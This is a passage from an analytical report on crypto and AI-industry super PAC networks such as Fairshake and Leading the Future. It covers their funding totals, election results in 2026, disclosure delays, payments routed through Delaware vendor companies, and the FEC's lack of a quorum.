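Line 23 is also less consistent with the FEC's model letter for super PACs, because the letter uses "contributions" for the payments that the treasurer promises not to make. The difference from Fairshake's "transfers" is only in wording.

Transfers from the hub to its affiliates make the network's income easy to overcount. Citation Needed puts the total at $80.8 million by adding $75.1 million for the hub, $5.5 million for Think Big and $250,000 for American Mission. But Think Big's figure appears to include $5 million it received from the hub in December 2025, which was already counted in the hub's income. Citation Needed leaves an identical payment from the hub out of American Mission's figure. Without the double count, the total is about $75.9 million, which matches the sum of the listed donors' gifts. The error may have occurred because a payment that the sender reports as a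 contribution is easy to mistake for new money.

### Announced and filed totals

The network has announced much larger sums than these. At the launch, the founders said more than $100 million was "already committed". Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) pointed out that they had announced more than $125 million by February 2026, while the hub's filings for 2025 showed $50.1 million in contributions. The announced total later passed $140 million.

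Part of the difference comes from which organisations the network counts. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that the $125 million covered both the super PACs and the affiliated nonprofit advocacy groups. Nonprofits do not report their donations to the FEC as super PACs do, and state committees generally report to state authorities. The network also said it began 2026 with $70 million in cash. The hub held $39.3 million on 31 December, and the two affiliates could have held at most $10.75 million, their entire income for the year. If the network's figure is right, other organisations must have held at least about $20 million.

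Leading the Future's founders named Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded the software company Palantir, as a supporter at the launch, and the network later listed him among its main donors for 2025. But he does not appear among the donors in the hub's report for that year or on Citation Needed's list for the network. His money may have gone to a nonprofit or a state committee.

Unpaid pledges probably explain another part. If the network had received all $125 million by the end of 2025 and had $70 million left, it would have spent $55 million in just over four months. The three federal committees could have spent at most $12 million of that, and the largest known expense outside them is Build American AI's $10 million campaign. Unless the nonprofits and state committees spent tens of millions more unnoticed, some of the $125 million had not yet arrived. The $25 million that Andreessen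 and Horowitz paid in February 2026 could have been one of these pledges.

The announced $140 million is about $64 million more than the corrected federal total of $75.9 million. State filings could explain some of the gap, but the FEC's records do not include the nonprofits' donations or any outstanding pledges.

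## What has the design achieved, and what does it hide?

Fairshake presents its success as a share of races won. It claimed a 91 percent win rate for 2024. After the November 2026 midterms, its spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorts the 2026 races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The total, 84 wins in 92 races, differs slightly from the spokesman's count. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side.

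A network can achieve a high win rate by backing favourites, even if its advertisements change no votes. For example, if it backs 80 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and 20 who each have an even chance, it should expect 76 wins from the first group and 10 from the second, a win rate of 86 percent.

Crypto groups have tended to back candidates who were already likely to win. In 2024, Stand With Crypto, the advocacy group that Coinbase founded, endorsed 39 candidates. Of these, 32 were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90 percent chance of winning, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

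Money for a safe candidate may still serve the industry. White argues that it rewards loyal lawmakers, who vote on crypto bills no matter how easily they won. But win rates don't measure whether the money helped the industry in this way.

### The expensive races

The contests where the networks spent most heavily are a better test, since their organisers presumably thought that money could matter there.

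| Contest in 2026 | What the network did | Cost | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | Fairshake backed Jon Husted and opposed Sherrod Brown | $56.6 million | Brown |
| Nebraska Senate | Fairshake opposed Dan Osborn | $13.5 million | Pete Ricketts |
| Illinois Senate, Democratic primary | Fairshake opposed Juliana Stratton | about $10 million | Stratton |
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores | $8.2 million | Micah Lasher |
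| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future backed Darline Graham | about $5 million | Annie Andrews |

Ohio allows a rough comparison between 2024 and 2026. Brown lost in 2024 after Defend American Jobs spent $40 million supporting his opponent, and Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". In 2026 the network spent more against him, other crypto groups brought the total to $64 million, and Brown beat Husted. The national mood probably mattered more than the advertisements in both years, since Donald Trump carried Ohio in 2024 and 2026 was a strong year for Democrats nationally. Husted might have lost by more without the advertisements, but Fairshake's claim to have removed Brown in 2024 now looks weaker.

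By White's count, Fairshake won only one of four competitive general elections. Besides the Ohio race, it lost House races in Michigan and in Wisconsin, where Bryan Steil, chair of the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat. It won in Nebraska, where the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts, beat Osborn, an independent. Osborn had also spoken well of crypto, so Fairshake was apparently protecting an ally on the Senate Banking Committee.

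The industry did better in primaries. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and 64 percent of it ($30.8 million) backed winners. The winners included the Republicans Barry Moore in Alabama and Andy Barr in Kentucky, and the Democrats Christian Menefee in Texas and Jasmine Clark in Georgia. The three largest losses that White lists all came from opposing Democrats: Stratton, La Shawn Ford in another Illinois race, and Oliver Gilbert in Florida. All three Democrats won in November.

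This pattern fits the purpose of the party affiliates, which are most useful when all the candidates belong to one party. But advertising also tends to work better in primaries because many voters barely know the candidates and cannot choose by party. A single super PAC would also benefit from advertising in primaries.

The industry's record in Congress is also mixed. Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law on crypto tokens tied to the dollar, in July 2025. The Senate blocked the broader Clarity Act in September 2026, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

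Fairshake may have more influence through races it never enters than through those it does. If a lawmaker supports a crypto bill to avoid a $10 million advertising campaign, that influence doesn't show up in Fairshake's win rate. In 2024 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". White expects Brown's return to make lawmakers less afraid.

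### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

By July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. Two had not yet had their primaries, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office.

A candidate who wins a primary with the network's help can still lose the general election. In North Carolina's 1st District, the network spent $509,000 helping Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary, and she then lost to the Democrat Don Davis.

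The network's largest campaign was against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state bill to regulate AI. Bores was running for an open House seat in New York City. When the network chose him as its first target in November 2025, he was far from the front of the field, and the attention boosted his campaign, according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). In June 2026 Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

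The result doesn't show whether the advertisements kept Bores out of Congress. Public First, a rival AI network, spent about $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is unclear whether Leading the Future gained a friendlier representative. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

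Sledge put the two networks' spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, but even that was 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent in all primaries.

Both networks then cut back. In a 29 October analysis for The Intercept, Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The figure covers Public First as well as Leading the Future, depends on outside ratings of which races were close, and leaves out the last days of the campaign. Leading the Future ended up spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites.

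The observers Sledge interviewed thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and worried about jobs. The network still had just over $20 million at the end of the cycle.

The South Carolina Senate race was the main exception. Two of the network's committees backed the Republican, Darline Graham, but she lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, so support from the AI industry may have lost Graham votes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

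### A rival with the same structure

Public First, which supports tighter regulation of AI, started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. The AI company Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the Public First network, on condition that the money not go to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million.

Like Leading the Future, Public First runs one arm for each party, so the two networks that took opposite sides in the Bores race had similar structures. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races by July, and Bores was the only one who lost.

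Its later results were more mixed. In Colorado it spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost his House seat in November. In Alabama it spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques in a Republican primary, and Marques then lost the general election. The party structure was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. A proper test of the structure would need a similar network without party affiliates for comparison.

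### Attacks from both parties

In October 2025 NBC News reported that Leading the Future had angered the White House. Officials disliked that Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, had worked for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader, and that the group could help Democrats regain seats in Congress. One official said that a group run by Schumer's acolytes "will not have the blessing of the president or his team", and that donors should "think twice" about getting on the wrong side of Trump's circle.

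The White House was bothered that a group with Trump's supporters among its donors was also helping Democrats. The dispute was not about policy. At the launch, Fortune (2025) had reported that the network would follow the approach of David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) noted that the network's nonprofit, like Trump, wanted federal rules in place of state ones. Vlasto's work for Schumer was also already public, since the founders had mentioned it in their press release.

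The warning did not scare off the largest donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the hub another $25 million in February 2026.

A group closer to Trump did appear the next month. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit run by former White House deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, said it would spend $100 million on Trump's AI agenda, and Sacks welcomed it. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported that it could find no election spending by the group and that the group's YouTube video had 15 views. The group's spokesperson replied that earlier reports of its spending and structure remained accurate.

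Leading the Future faced the opposite complaint from the left. In April 2026, Tech Oversight (2026) published a letter urging Democratic members of Congress, including Yvette Clarke and Josh Gottheimer, to disavow the network's endorsement. The letter called the network "funded by Donald Trump's biggest backers".

A separate affiliate for each party did not prevent these attacks. The White House objected to the hub's leader, and the letter criticized the hub's donors. The leader and the donors were easy to identify. A voter who sees only an advertisement has less information about who leads and funds the group behind it.

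### What can voters find out in time?

Critics such as White argue that party-specific names hide from primary voters that the money has a common source. The counterargument is that the donors and transfers are public. Both points are partly right, and how much a voter can learn depends on when and how hard they look.

Someone who sees Think Big's name in an advertisement's disclaimer must look up Think Big's reports to find Leading the Future, and then Leading the Future's reports to find donors such as Andreessen Horowitz's founders and the Brockmans. If Leading the Future bought the advertisement itself, they could skip the first step, and they would see the same name in both parties' primaries.

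Reporting dates also delay disclosure. American Mission received $5 million from the hub on 15 December 2025 and began advertising that month. Its year-end report, which disclosed the payment, is dated 30 January 2026. For about six weeks, voters could see the advertisements but could not confirm from the affiliate's reports who had paid for them. The report still came out before the first congressional primaries in March.

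In the Ohio race, Fairshake reported its September transfer on 20 October, after early voting had begun. Voters could already have learned from earlier reports that Fairshake funded Defend American Jobs and who Fairshake's main donors were, so the delay hid the size of the latest payment more than its source.

A committee that starts late can conceal more of its funding until after the vote. For instance, if Building the Future received the money for its Graham advertisements after 14 October, it did not have to name the source until a month after South Carolina voted. Any donor can set up a new super PAC shortly before an election, but an existing hub has the staff and money to do it quickly.

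The claim that the money is public also doesn't hold for Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors. Even a disclosed gift can be hard to find. Joe Lonsdale's name is missing from the hub's list of donors, but at least part of his support went directly to American Mission, the Republican affiliate. Campaign Legal Center (2026) found that American Mission had received $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, Inc., which Lonsdale appears to control.

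### The payments to two Delaware companies

The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, reported this gift in a complaint to the FEC in May 2026. The complaint's main accusation concerns the affiliates' payments to two companies. Think Big had paid Lantern Production Consultants LLC 96.8 percent of its $6.7 million in spending, and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge Media Group LLC 94.4 percent of its $4.4 million.

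Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and have no website. The only other client the Campaign Legal Center found was American Mission Florida, the state committee that Leading the Future funds and that also pays Summit Ridge. Yet the affiliates reported buying a wide range of services from the two companies. Think Big's payments to Lantern covered polling, television advertisements, direct mail and text messages, among other things.

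Federal law requires a super PAC to list whom it pays, but it does not always have to list subcontractors. The FEC set out the exception in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign. It considered whether

- the vendor was separate from the committee and had no staff in common with it;
- the two negotiated at arm's length;
- the vendor expected to have other clients.

The complaint argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail this test and merely pass money to the firms that do the work. If so, the affiliates should have named those firms.

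The evidence was stronger in an older case. The Senate campaign of Louis "Woody" Jenkins used its media vendor to pay a phone-bank company, though the vendor played no part in the phone-bank work. Jenkins admitted doing this to hide the campaign's link to the company, which had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. The complaint against Leading the Future's affiliates relies on circumstantial evidence and does not identify the firms that ultimately received the money, or who owns or runs the two companies.

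The affiliates could also point to a more recent decision, in which three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign committee. They argued that a committee must name a subcontractor only if the vendor is merely a conduit for the money. The Campaign Legal Center calls that reading legally flawed and has challenged the dismissal in court. Under the commissioners' narrower rule, the FEC could require the affiliates to name subcontractors only if it found that Lantern and Summit Ridge did little more than forward the payments.

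The practice continued after the complaint. By late October Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's reporting. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

These payments are separate from the hub design. Passing money through a hub makes it harder to see who gave it, while paying a company that hires others makes it harder to see who received it. Fairshake uses a hub too, but its Republican affiliate names the firms that make its advertisements and buy its airtime. A single super PAC with no affiliates could pay everyone through a company like Lantern.

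Hiding vendors can also make illegal coordination harder to detect. A super PAC and a campaign that hire the same consultant could share plans through that consultant, so the FEC's coordination rules cover common vendors. If a report names only Lantern, outsiders can't check whether one of the firms behind it also works for a candidate.

### An FEC without a quorum

The FEC could not act on the complaint when it arrived. The agency needs four commissioners to open an investigation or approve a penalty, and it had had fewer than four since 1 May 2025, according to its notice to a court (FEC, 2026). Throughout the midterm campaign it had only two. Staff continued to publish reports, so the public could see the payments to Lantern and Summit Ridge even though the agency could not rule on them.

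A Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees to the FEC, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote on 1 December 2026, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The full Senate expected to vote on them on 7 December. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting and that about a third were nearing the five-year limit for civil penalties.

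The complaint against American Mission and Think Big is not among the urgent ones, since that limit would not begin to affect their payments until late 2030. But all four commissioners would have to agree to pursue it, because, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, the law generally requires four votes for the agency's main decisions. The two sitting commissioners are Democrats, so both new Republicans would have to join them.
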